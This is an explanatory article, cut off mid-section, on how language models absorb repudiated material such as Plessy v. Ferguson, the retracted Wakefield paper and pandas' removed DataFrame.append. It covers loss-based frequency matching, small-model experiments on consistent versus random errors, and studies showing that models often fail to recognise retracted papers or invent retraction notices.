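# How language models should learn from text that was later repudiated

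## What repudiated material is and how it enters training data

Large language models learn from text written over several centuries, and much of it has since been repudiated. Courts overrule their own decisions, journals retract papers, software maintainers delete functions, and societies abandon moral views that respectable people once held. Most of this text survives in archives and on the web, where developers collect it along with text that is still valid and train models on both.

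In 1896 the US Supreme Court decided *Plessy v. Ferguson*, a case about segregated transport. It accepted the doctrine of "separate but equal", under which a state treats the races equally if it gives them substantially equal facilities, even separate ones. In 1954, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote for a unanimous Court that separate schools are inherently unequal. The opinion also says, "Any language in Plessy v. Ferguson contrary to this finding is rejected," according to the transcript on the National Archives' *Brown v. Board of Education (1954)* page.

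A well-known scientific example is the 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that purported to link the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine to autism. Ten of its authors withdrew the causal interpretation in 2004, and the journal's editors retracted the whole paper in 2010.

The software example is `DataFrame.append`, a method that added rows to a table in pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data. The maintainers deprecated it in version 1.4.0, which meant it still worked but they advised against using it, and removed it in version 2.0.0. pandas' *What's new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* lists `concat()` as the replacement.

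In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun told the US Senate that slavery was "a positive good", and many educated people in the American South agreed with him in print. No institution ever retracted that view. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, but the arguments for slavery lost their standing more slowly.

### What counts as repudiated

Text counts as *repudiated* when a community or authority once accepted its claim, rule, method or view and later withdrew or rejected it. The *status* of a claim, rule or method is whether it stands, is repudiated in whole or part, or is contested. A *notice* is the separate text that announces a repudiation, such as a retraction notice, an overruling opinion or a deprecation warning. A repudiated item may have a *successor* that replaced it.

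A plain error was never accepted as authoritative, so if a blogger dates *Brown* to 1945, no authority has to retract anything. The distinction isn't always clear, though. The European Union publishes corrigenda, which are official corrections to the text of its laws. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) gives the example of a 2002 directive whose French version required certain records to be kept for at least one year. The corrected text requires two. The one-year rule began as a slip, but the EU published it as law and then withdrew it, so it fits the definition as a very small repudiation.

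A changed fact is a separate case. A 2023 article that calls Rishi Sunak Britain's prime minister was correct when it was published, and nobody has rejected it since. It is out of date because the office changed hands. Repudiated rulings and code are partly similar, since they can also be correct for their time or version. States could lawfully segregate in 1920, and `DataFrame.append` works in pandas 1.3. But in these cases somebody with authority decided against the rule or the function.

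Material is contested rather than repudiated when the community hasn't yet decided whether to reject it. Journal editors can formally mark a paper as contested by publishing an expression of concern while an investigation is still running. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) reports 2,293 expressions of concern and 46,087 retractions. A dataset builder who labels a paper under an expression of concern as repudiated prejudges the outcome of the investigation.

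Repudiated also doesn't mean false. A journal may retract a plagiarised paper whose findings are perfectly sound.

### How the four kinds differ

| | Court ruling | Research paper | Library function | Moral view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who repudiates | The same court or a higher one | Authors, editors or publisher | The maintainers | No single body |
| Formal notice | A later opinion, not always explicit | Retraction notice | Deprecation warning and release notes | None |
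| Partial? | Often | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Reversible? | Yes | Yes, but rarely | Yes | Yes, as opinion shifts |
| Successor | Usually a new rule | Often none | Usually, by name | An opposing principle |

Court rulings are the messiest of the four, despite their formality. Warren's sentence rejected only language in *Plessy* contrary to "this finding", and the holding that followed covered only "the field of public education". *Plessy* itself was about transport. So on the day after *Brown*, the doctrine was invalid in schools and undecided elsewhere. Warren's opinion also never uses the word "overruled", so a corpus search for it would miss one of the most famous repudiations in American law.

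The official lists have the same problem. GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) warns that readers must sometimes deduce an overruling from related cases, and that lists will therefore differ. Researchers deal with this by using strict criteria. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) counts a decision as overruled only when a majority of the Court explicitly said so, and excludes decisions that the Court merely limited, distinguished or discredited. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* uses a slightly looser test, which also accepts "functionally equivalent" language, and finds that 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings through its 2024 term, or under 1%, overturned an earlier one. That count leaves out the more common case, described by the news outlet KEYT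 in 2026, in which the Court moves away from a precedent without formally overruling it.

A court can later overrule a decision that overruled an earlier one. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Maryland v. Wirtz*, a 1968 decision on applying federal wage law to state employees, and in 1985 it overruled the 1976 decision. A 1980 label marking *Wirtz* as overruled would have misled readers by 1986.

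The process is tidier for papers. Publishers can correct a paper, retract it, or, in the most severe cases, remove it from public view. A retraction can come in stages, as with the Wakefield paper, whose interpretation was retracted six years before the rest. Retractions are rarely reversed. Oppenlaender found 98 reinstatements among 49,268 entries, 86 of them at a single publisher, Elsevier. A retracted paper usually has no successor, so a model that has "unlearned" a fraudulent trial's finding has nothing in particular to put in its place.

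Code is the easiest kind, because the maintainers have full authority over it and usually name the replacement. But the same release notes record the removal of `DataFrame.lookup()` with no replacement listed, and the removal of several arguments from `read_csv()`, though the function itself remains. The status of code also depends on the version in use. `DataFrame.append` is current and correct for a programmer who has to use pandas 1.3.

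Moral views fit the definition least well. For example, no institution had the authority to accept the defence of slavery on everyone's behalf, many people rejected it at the time (above all the enslaved), and it has no single date of repudiation. Its rejection is recorded across a large body of later argument, law and testimony, and dataset builders have nothing like a retraction database to consult.

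### What training does with a document

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of its development, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *parameters*, to improve its predictions across a body of text called the *corpus*. Modern corpora contain trillions of tokens.

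Most developers don't publish their training data. An exception is the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the corpus and two working models trained on it. The corpus could contain all four kinds of repudiated material. It includes 40 million pages of American court decisions and opinions from the last 365 years, almost certainly including *Plessy*. It also includes many research papers, a large collection of open-source code, programming questions and answers from StackExchange, and pre-1929 books that US libraries digitised and whose copyright has expired. Because of this last source, a corpus built to respect copyright leans towards old books, and so towards old moral views.

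Training works by reducing a number called the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given the tokens before it. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Separate facilities are constitutional." If the model gives "constitutional" a probability of 0.5 after the first three words, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to make "constitutional" more likely after those words.

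The formula's only inputs are each token and the tokens before it. It has no term for whether a sentence is true, whether it was good law in 1920 and is bad law now, or whether another document rejects it. A token from an 1896 opinion therefore counts the same toward the total as a token from a 1954 opinion.

Suppose ten passages open with identical words. Nine then state the old rule and one states the new rule. If the model gives the old rule probability $p$, its average loss at that point is $-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.9$. A model that minimizes this loss therefore continues with the old rule nine times out of ten. By the same calculation, if nine passages stated the valid rule and one the repudiated rule, it would continue with the valid rule nine times out of ten.

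A language model can learn that something was repudiated the way it learns anything else, from however much text mentions the fact. A passage that begins "the retracted 1998 study by Wakefield" continues differently from one that begins "a 1998 study by Wakefield", and a model reduces its loss by learning the difference.

*Fine-tuning* follows pretraining and trains the model further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of text, often questions paired with good answers. The loss is commonly the same as in pretraining, but computed only on the answer. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) write it as $-\log p_\theta(a \mid q)$ for an answer $a$ to a question $q$, for the material they want a model to keep. A developer can use fine-tuning to reward answers such as "that paper was retracted", but someone has to know about the retraction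 and include it in the example.

### How the original loses its notice

Journals deliberately publish retraction notices separately from the original articles. Under the medical editors' rules in ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, a retraction should appear as a separate, indexed item with its own heading, the retraction and the article should link to each other, and the retracted article should stay public with a clear label on every version. This works well for people reading on the journal's website, but a training corpus is mostly plain text, and the links are easily lost. When Gracia checked 3,001 papers in peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers that developers use for pretraining, only three still had a references section. Even if a retraction notice gets into such a corpus, there is little to connect it to the paper it withdraws.

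Training data often includes a retracted paper but no mention of its retraction. Gracia matched titles and years against a database of retractions and estimated that the peS2o corpus contains about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly one in three of those searched for. For 79% of a checked sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. The first check of the matching failed, but a second, on 150 new cases, found 145 correct matches. Gracia co-founded a company that makes related tools, and an AI model did nearly all of the reading and checking, so the percentages may be off, though only a very large error would eliminate the problem.

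The clearest example in the same study comes from law. EurlexResources, a training dataset of EU legislation, holds the acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigendum among the 337,204 documents checked. Of the 2,082 corrected passages that could be tested, 1,989 still contained the error. Whoever collected the data took the original acts but not the correction notices, quite possibly without knowing the notices existed.

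Copies of the original can stay online with no notice that it was repudiated. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* reports that 27 of the 46 retracted Covid-19 articles it covers remained online as unmarked full texts or abstracts, chiefly on preprint servers and ResearchGate. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* reports that 98 of 120 retracted papers carried a clear label on at least one public version, so 22 had no clear label on any. Software documentation has the same problem on a smaller scale. The `DataFrame.append` page in the pandas 1.5 manual recommends `concat()` instead, but an older version of the page, still online at pandas, explains how to call the method without any warning.

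Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, read the 881 works that cited the Wakefield paper between its partial retraction in March 2004 and March 2019. Of these, 493 mentioned at least one of the paper's two retractions and 388 mentioned neither, so the two retraction notices are far outnumbered by documents that cite the paper without mentioning them. But 838 of the 1,153 works that had cited the paper since 1998 were critical of it, and by 2018 nearly nine in ten citing works noted a retraction. A model trained on that literature would have plenty of evidence against the paper's claim.

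Wakefield is close to the best case because the scandal was so public. An ordinary retracted paper gets little discussion. In a random sample of 397, Gracia found that 53% were cited a year or more after retraction, with a median of one citation per paper. Nobody writes a rebuttal to a paper like that, and the retraction notice may be the only text that records its status. This probably helps explain why Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, got wrong answers from three models on more than 80% of 161 retracted articles. Those were high-profile cases, though, which ought to have been easier.

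The delay before repudiation makes the imbalance worse. The Supreme Court decisions in the Pew count had stood for about 29 years on average before the Court overturned them, and ten had stood for a century or more. Until then, lawyers, judges and textbook writers correctly described them as good law. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that protected the heads of some federal agencies from dismissal, as Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports. A corpus completed in May 2026, however carefully collected, holds up to 91 years of text that relies on the old decision and no notice that it was overruled.

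### Two aims that can conflict

People want a model, among other things, not to act on repudiated material. It shouldn't advise a parent to refuse a vaccine because of the Wakefield paper, cite *Plessy* to a court as good law, or write `DataFrame.append` into a program that will run on pandas 2.0. It also shouldn't reason from the premise that some people may own others.

The model should also still be able to describe the material accurately. A law student needs to know what *Plessy* held. A programmer with a ten-year-old codebase needs to know what `DataFrame.append` did before replacing it. Someone checking an old review article needs to know which of its sources were later retracted and what they had claimed. A historian of slavery needs Calhoun's argument as Calhoun made it, without softening.

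The obvious way to serve the first aim, keeping the material out of the model, conflicts with the obvious way to serve the second, which is to include it. How serious the conflict is depends on whether a model can learn that people once made a claim without also treating the claim as true, which is an empirical question. Simple deletion is a problem in either case, because a notice has to identify what it withdraws. ICMJE requires every retraction to include a full citation of the original and an explanation of what went wrong. Warren's opinion in *Brown* states the "separate but equal" doctrine, traces it to *Plessy* and goes through six later cases that involved it before rejecting it. Deleting every document that sets out the doctrine would therefore delete *Brown* as well.

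## How training chooses between contradictory versions

A model that minimises its loss repeats contradictory versions of a claim in proportion to how often each appears in the corpus, unless the surrounding text helps predict which version comes next. This is called *frequency matching*. If 80 documents state the old rule on a legal question and 20 state the new one, the model gives the old rule a probability of 0.8 and the new rule a probability of 0.2.

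The answer a user sees then depends on how the software picks words from those probabilities. If it samples from them, about one answer in five states the new rule. If it always takes the most likely option (greedy decoding), every answer states the old rule, even though the model has also learned the new one. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes both outcomes and points out that pretraining raises the probability of every answer in the corpus, although we would like the model to choose between them.

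Large models seem to come fairly close to this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have had only pretraining, are "remarkably calibrated" in the meaning of their answers. Roughly, if a calibrated model gives the same answer in 80% of its samples, that answer is right about 80% of the time. This evidence is indirect because calibration compares answers with the truth, not with counts in the corpus.

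### When the context separates the versions

Real documents differ in more than the disputed rule, and a model can use the differences. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, work out how much one piece of context, the year, can help. Let $I$ be the fact in question, $V$ the version of it that a document states, and $Y$ the year. Without the year, the best possible model still has an average loss of $H(V \mid I)$, the entropy (or unpredictability) of the mixture of versions. With the year, the remaining loss is $H(V \mid I, Y)$. The difference is the information that the year carries about the version:

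$$H(V \mid I) - H(V \mid I, Y) = \mathrm{MI}(V; Y \mid I)$$

For the 80/20 mixture, $H(V \mid I)$ is about 0.72 bits. If every document written before the overruling states the old rule and every later one states the new rule, conditioning on the year removes all of that loss.

Dates rarely separate the two rules perfectly. Suppose ten of the 80 old-rule documents were written after the overruling, by people who hadn't heard about it. Then 20 of the 30 later documents state the new rule. A model that knows it is completing a later document gives the new rule a probability of two thirds, and the remaining loss, averaged over all 100 documents, is about 0.28 bits. Knowing the year reduces the loss a lot, but even the best possible model still gives the overruled rule a one-in-three chance when the question is about current law. If nothing in the question hints at its date, the model again gives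 the old rule a probability of 0.8 and the new rule 0.2.

Models can also use context other than dates. They can learn to favor particular tagged sources, and they respond to writing style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in different styles. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on equal numbers of each version. The model gave the newspaper-style version more probability than the novel-style one in 63.9% of comparisons, and more than the social-media one in 60.7%. It favored correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5% of comparisons, and favored newspaper and scientific-report styles about equally.

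This preference is a problem for repudiated material, because court opinions and journal articles are among the most formal kinds of text. A retracted paper has the style that gained probability in these tests, while the forum post that mentions the retraction may not. But the preference reversed when Li and colleagues added data in which the novel-style version agreed with neutral text nine times out of ten. They attribute this to models using style as a clue to whether a text agrees with the majority of the data.

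Agreement with the majority also appears in research on how models represent truth. Language models develop an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for it in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. The models learned to lower their loss on the second statement by predicting it less confidently when the first was wrong. Real text has a weaker version of this pattern. In a corpus of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance.

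That could help with some repudiated text. An old medical textbook that contains one abandoned theory probably contains several, so it makes sense for a model to treat its claims as a group. But in this work "true" means the answer that is frequent in the training data, so the old rule in the 80 documents counts as true.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Nothing described so far would make a model favour the correct version because it is correct. A model might do so if correct answers are easier to learn than wrong ones. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small transformers from scratch on a corpus that contained both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problems.

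Each main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format. For example, the correct solution simplifies $3(2x + 5) - 4x$ to $2x + 15$. In the *random error* corpus, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary slip, which might give $2x + 11$ instead. In the *consistent error* corpus (Krestnikov's word is "coherent"), the wrong solutions all followed one false rule for each type of problem. For example, they might always expand $a(b + c)$ as $ab + c$.

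Krestnikov shows that scoring models by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of a single wrong one is biased toward the correct solution. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, as frequency matching requires, but can't predict which of ten possible errors will appear, so it gives each one 0.05. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single error, even though the model gives correct and wrong answers the same total probability.

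The fix is to add up every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible wrong ones.

In the corpus, the correct solution to a problem occurs once, one wrong solution occurs once, and the other possible wrong solutions never occur. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct solution half of the total probability, however it divides the other half among the wrong solutions. The null value for the correct solution's share is therefore 0.5, and a higher share means that training has favoured the correct solution beyond its frequency.

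The table shows the average share in each condition, over four training runs.

| Parameters | Random errors | Consistent errors | Consistent errors, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

A model with 86 million parameters assigns 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer when the competing answers are random errors, nine points more than frequency matching predicts. The figure was 59.4% on a second corpus made with a different generator. The biased one-on-one comparison would have put the correct answer ahead in 87.4% of cases, greatly overstating the effect.

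The figures for the smaller models are low because very small models spread probability over strings that never occurred, not because they assign extra probability to errors. In a related test on a corpus with no errors, the correct answer's share was only 64.1% at 3.5 million parameters, but 99.7% at 86 million.

When the errors were consistent, models gave the true solution higher probability in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons, so they showed no preference for truth at any size. They didn't prefer falsehood either, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings automatically get more probability. Among answers of equal length, the share was close to 50%.

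The difference also appeared when the models had to write out solutions to new problems. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% correctly, compared with 35.5% for those trained with consistent errors. Krestnikov also tried consistent errors in ordinary prose, replacing names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models ranked the original paragraph above the altered one slightly less than half the time.

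#### What happens when the errors outnumber the truth

These experiments include a close counterpart to the 80/20 example. When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model assigned the false solution the higher probability in 90.4% of pairs. When 60% did, the figure was 72.2%. The comparison is fair because each problem had only one false solution.

With four different random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct answer a 20% share. At 86 million parameters, its share was 36.1%. So an outnumbered correct answer can exceed its share of the training data when the errors differ from each other, but it did not when the errors all followed one rule.

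#### Predictability, and a withdrawn explanation

A further experiment varied how predictable the errors were while keeping the set of possible errors the same. Each multiplication problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. In one corpus, the generator picked among them at random. In another, it used the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem to look up an amount to add to the correct product. Krestnikov calls this rule a *learnable selector* because a model can learn the pattern and predict which wrong answer will appear.

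With random selection, the correct share was between 54.5% and 56.8% in models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. With the learnable selector it fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the selector depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn, the share was just under 50%.

The drop below 50% suggests that errors compete better with correct answers when a model can predict them, but the evidence is limited. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65.1% of the probability against the wrong answer that the selector chose. The models may simply have become less confident in their arithmetic, and the two corpora didn't contain identical problems.

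Krestnikov has largely withdrawn the explanation that the paper's title refers to. It starts from the fact that minimising the loss is mathematically equivalent to compressing the data. A model can store a correct method once and reuse it, but it has to memorise each random error separately, so perhaps training favours correct answers because those answers compress better. If so, the model should assign less probability to a false system the more complicated that system is.

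Krestnikov ran two experiments to test the compression explanation, and neither supported it. The first used several competing false rules. Going from one false rule to two left the correct answer's share of the probability almost unchanged (47.9%, then 47.8%). Its success in one-on-one comparisons rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, but this was because the wrong probability was split between two answers. The second experiment used a single false rule that added an amount from a stored table, and made the table longer. The correct answer's share should have risen under the theory, but at 86 million parameters it fell from 55.6% with one stored number to 51.3% with 64. Krestnikov keeps compression as the motivation for the work but no longer presents it as a mechanism that the experiments measured.

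The 55.6% is odd because a table with one number is a consistent false rule, yet the correct answer beat it at every model size. That rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why it did worse than the other consistent rules. In another variant, problems with consistent errors also contained checks that drew on other areas of mathematics, and the correct solution won between 60.5% and 70.9% of one-on-one comparisons. The share is not available for that test, so the result is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a false rule does worse when it conflicts with other things the model has learned.

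#### What this suggests about repudiated text

Most repudiated material resembles the consistent errors more than the random ones. "Separate but equal" was a doctrine that courts applied in case after case, and a model could learn to apply it too. `DataFrame.append` behaves the same way in every old tutorial. A misprint, like the one-year retention period in the French version of the EU directive, is closer to a random error, at least until other documents copy it. If Krestnikov's results carry over, a model trained only on next-token prediction may not learn to reject an overruled doctrine or an old programming interface, and may reproduce it as often as it appears in the corpus.

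That is an extrapolation from small models and mathematics, and it could be wrong in either direction. In mathematics, the correct answer follows from rules that the rest of the corpus also uses. In law, nothing comparable makes the current doctrine easier to predict than the old one, so even the modest advantage that correct answers had over random errors might disappear. But the experimental corpora also left out most of what surrounds repudiated text in practice, including notices, dates and judges' explanations of why the old rule was wrong. For example, programmers post questions about the error they get when they call `DataFrame.append` in pandas 2.0, and a model trained on those posts could learn to associate the old method with failure.

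### Training order

The order in which a model learned an old version and a new one could also help separate them. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) found that models retain some record of this order.

In one experiment, researchers took facts about 16,000 historical figures and replaced each name with a made-up alias, so that the model couldn't identify the person from its pretraining. They divided the aliases into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a billion-parameter model, on one group after another. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a network computes internally while processing text, to tell whether the model had learned an alias in the first stage or the last. On aliases the probe hadn't seen before, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart.

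The model could also use this information. After a two-stage version of the experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the model to identify which stage an alias came from, and it was correct for 79.8% of aliases not included in that fine-tuning. They don't claim that models use this information in normal operation.

The order in which a model learns from texts usually doesn't reflect when they were written. Developers typically shuffle their corpora before pretraining, as Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. A model might therefore process *Brown* early in training and *Plessy* weeks later, and even a perfect memory of that order would not show which decision came first.

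Repetition further obscures the order in which the model learned its texts. When the researchers trained the model again on an early group, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the signal, and extra passes through a group moved it in the same direction. After 30 passes through all six groups mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. If pretraining works similarly, a famous repudiated text that later documents keep quoting would look recent. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, on models of up to eight billion parameters, and didn't test what happens when one stage contradicts another.

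A developer could train on old documents first and new ones last. Zhao and Zhu tried this with artificial biographies of people who change jobs and employers between 2000 and 2024. Models trained in date order mostly gave the latest value and did badly on questions about earlier years, even when every record began with its year. Consecutive records of the same person almost always agreed, so the year barely helped the models predict the next record. They measured that using the year lowered the prediction loss by at most 0.01 bits per record in date order and 0.69 bits after shuffling. Models trained on shuffled records had to use the year, and could answer questions about any period.

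Training on repudiated material in strict date order would therefore make the model favour the current rule, but it would struggle to tell a student what the law was in 1920. Zhao and Zhu avoided this problem in their setting by shuffling the older records and leaving only the recent ones in date order, which gave high accuracy on both the past and the present.

A model can't identify which claims still stand from document dates alone, even if the dates are exact. The Thirteenth Amendment is older than the repudiated *Plessy* decision and is still in force. A 2012 article may cite the Wakefield paper without mentioning its 2010 retraction. When a journal retracts a paper and no new finding replaces it, the retracted claim may remain the latest answer in the corpus, so a model that gives the latest answer will repeat it.

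## Whether models recognise retracted papers and overruled rulings

Dates alone don't show whether a document has been retracted or overruled, so a model needs the notice or some other text that reports it. Models have mostly done poorly on tests of whether they recognise retracted papers and overruled rulings, and many of these tests can't show why.

When a model discusses a retracted paper without a warning, its training data may never have mentioned the retraction, or may have mentioned it too rarely for the model to learn it. The model may also have learned about the retraction but fail to connect it with the title or abstract that a user supplies. Or it may be able to make that connection but mention the retraction only if the user asks.

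The fix depends on why the model fails to warn about a retraction. If the retraction notice is missing from the training data, a developer can add it. If the notice is there but the model doesn't link it to the paper, adding it again may not help if the two are still in separate documents. If the model makes the link but doesn't mention the retraction, it needs no new data about retractions, but the developer has to train or instruct it to give warnings.

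### Models working from memory

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose training data ended on 1 October 2023. They chose from 56,705 articles that databases listed as retracted or questionable, selecting those with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Of the 217 they used, about two thirds had a plain retraction notice. Journals had corrected or replaced most of the others, or published an expression of concern about them.

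The researchers gave the model each article's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to grade the research on the four-star scale of the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national assessment of university research. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. For 73% of the articles, the average grade was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Only eight articles drew their first serious criticism after the model's training cutoff, so the cutoff doesn't explain these results.

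A mistake in the study suggests the model could use a retraction notice when it had one. For two further articles, the researchers accidentally submitted the notice instead of the abstract, and the model gave them average grades of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. These are only two cases, though, and the grades may be low because a retraction notice contains little research to grade.

This test can't distinguish between the three failures. Thelwall and colleagues asked for a grade without mentioning retraction, so a model could have known about every retraction and still produced the same reports. They looked for indirect signs of such knowledge in the reports on the 27 articles with the lowest grades. The model mostly gave ordinary criticisms, such as a small sample or a lack of novelty. In five cases it described the topic, but not the article, as controversial.

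They also tested the claims without the papers. They took 61 claims from retracted articles, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. About 66% of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research, and only 1% called it false. For 12 claims, all ten answers called the claim true.

A retracted claim can still be true, so some of these answers may have been right. At least one wrongly endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of that species is a forgery, and the journal had retracted the article in 2012. Answers about prominent health topics were more cautious. For five claims, all ten answers expressed doubt or disagreement, and three of those claims concerned Covid-19.

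#### Asking directly

Asking a model directly whether a paper was retracted should reveal most of the notices that its other answers leave out. In the 2026 study, Thelwall put this question to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for 161 prominent retracted articles from the same collection. The models had no web access, but their training data extended at least nine months past the last retraction. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%).

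All three models recognised the same 14 articles, whereas chance would predict an overlap of about half an article, so the correct answers weren't lucky guesses. The models also rarely flagged valid papers as retracted. Thelwall ran the same check on 34,070 articles from eight journals and, using the full texts, got 55 false flags in about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11%. Nearly as many answers were unusable because they were missing or in the wrong format.

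Even when the models correctly said that a paper had been retracted, they usually gave the wrong reason. For a famous paper on superconductivity, Gemma 3 cited fabricated data and results that others couldn't reproduce. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed where the materials came from, how the authors made the measurements and how they processed the data. When the models wrongly said that a valid paper had been retracted, they often invented a detailed notice. One was attributed to the editors of a different journal and described copied text and equations that didn't exist.

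The models don't seem to have inferred retractions from flaws in the papers. When Thelwall asked them to find "clear errors" in the valid articles, they reported errors in most of the articles, and Gemma 3 did so in at least 97% of those it assessed from each journal. If the models had used those judgements to identify retractions, they would have classified most of the valid articles as retracted.

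The reason they missed the other retractions is less clear. Thelwall suggests that models may lose the information, or may store it but fail to retrieve it when given a title and abstract. These explanations correspond to missing and unlinked notices. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the models to answer from the title and abstract. Many replies said only that the supplied text gave no sign of a retraction. A model might have stored the fact of the retraction but treated the task as searching the abstract for the word.

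Gracia found that the peS2o corpus usually doesn't mention a paper's retraction, so missing notices are a likely problem for obscure papers. They are a weaker explanation for Thelwall's articles, which were widely publicised. To tell whether notices are missing from the training data or are there but the model doesn't connect them to the papers, a researcher would have to search a model's training data for the notices and then question the same model about the same papers. None of the studies described here did both.

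Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes the best evidence for unlinked notices, a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which ones journals had retracted. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with exceptionally many retractions, and 50 of his valid papers. The other 32 were by different people named J. Boldt.

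On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other authors named Boldt. This suggests that they had learned to associate Boldt with retractions but hadn't learned which of his papers were retracted. The false positive rate is far higher than Thelwall's 0.11%, perhaps because Thelwall showed the models one ordinary article at a time, while Metze's list was full of work by a notorious author.

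The answers also changed when the researchers questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later. Some now called papers "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted. Metze considers such hedged answers useless in practice.

### Looking up status at answer time

Many chatbots and research tools now use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. RAG can also find the current status of a paper or ruling.

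A lookup can catch repudiations that happen after the training cutoff, which no treatment of existing training data can do. For example, a search could find the opinion that overruled *Humphrey's Executor* even if the model's training data predate that opinion. Keeping the search current also requires only a new database entry rather than more training.

But this works only if the system runs the check, the source carries the notice, and the warning reaches the user.

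Models can use a clear label once it is in the prompt. Gracia tested this with 59 errors that the EU had officially corrected. Five models first answered questions about the errors without any documents. Of the answers that gave one version, 45% gave the erroneous one, and only one answer in 295 amounted to "I don't know". Gracia then showed the models the original and corrected passages side by side and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second.

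Adding the name of the legal act made no difference. But when each passage had its date and a label marking it as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. Mistral 7B, the smallest, reached 65%. This was an easy test because the models were also told that one version came from a corrigendum. Still, it suggests that the larger models mainly lacked information about each passage's status and could use it when they had it.

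#### Tools that search

Real tools have to find that information themselves. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, made up of the ten most cited (including the Wakefield paper) and five recent retractions. For each article, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article. They then asked whether it had been retracted, and why.

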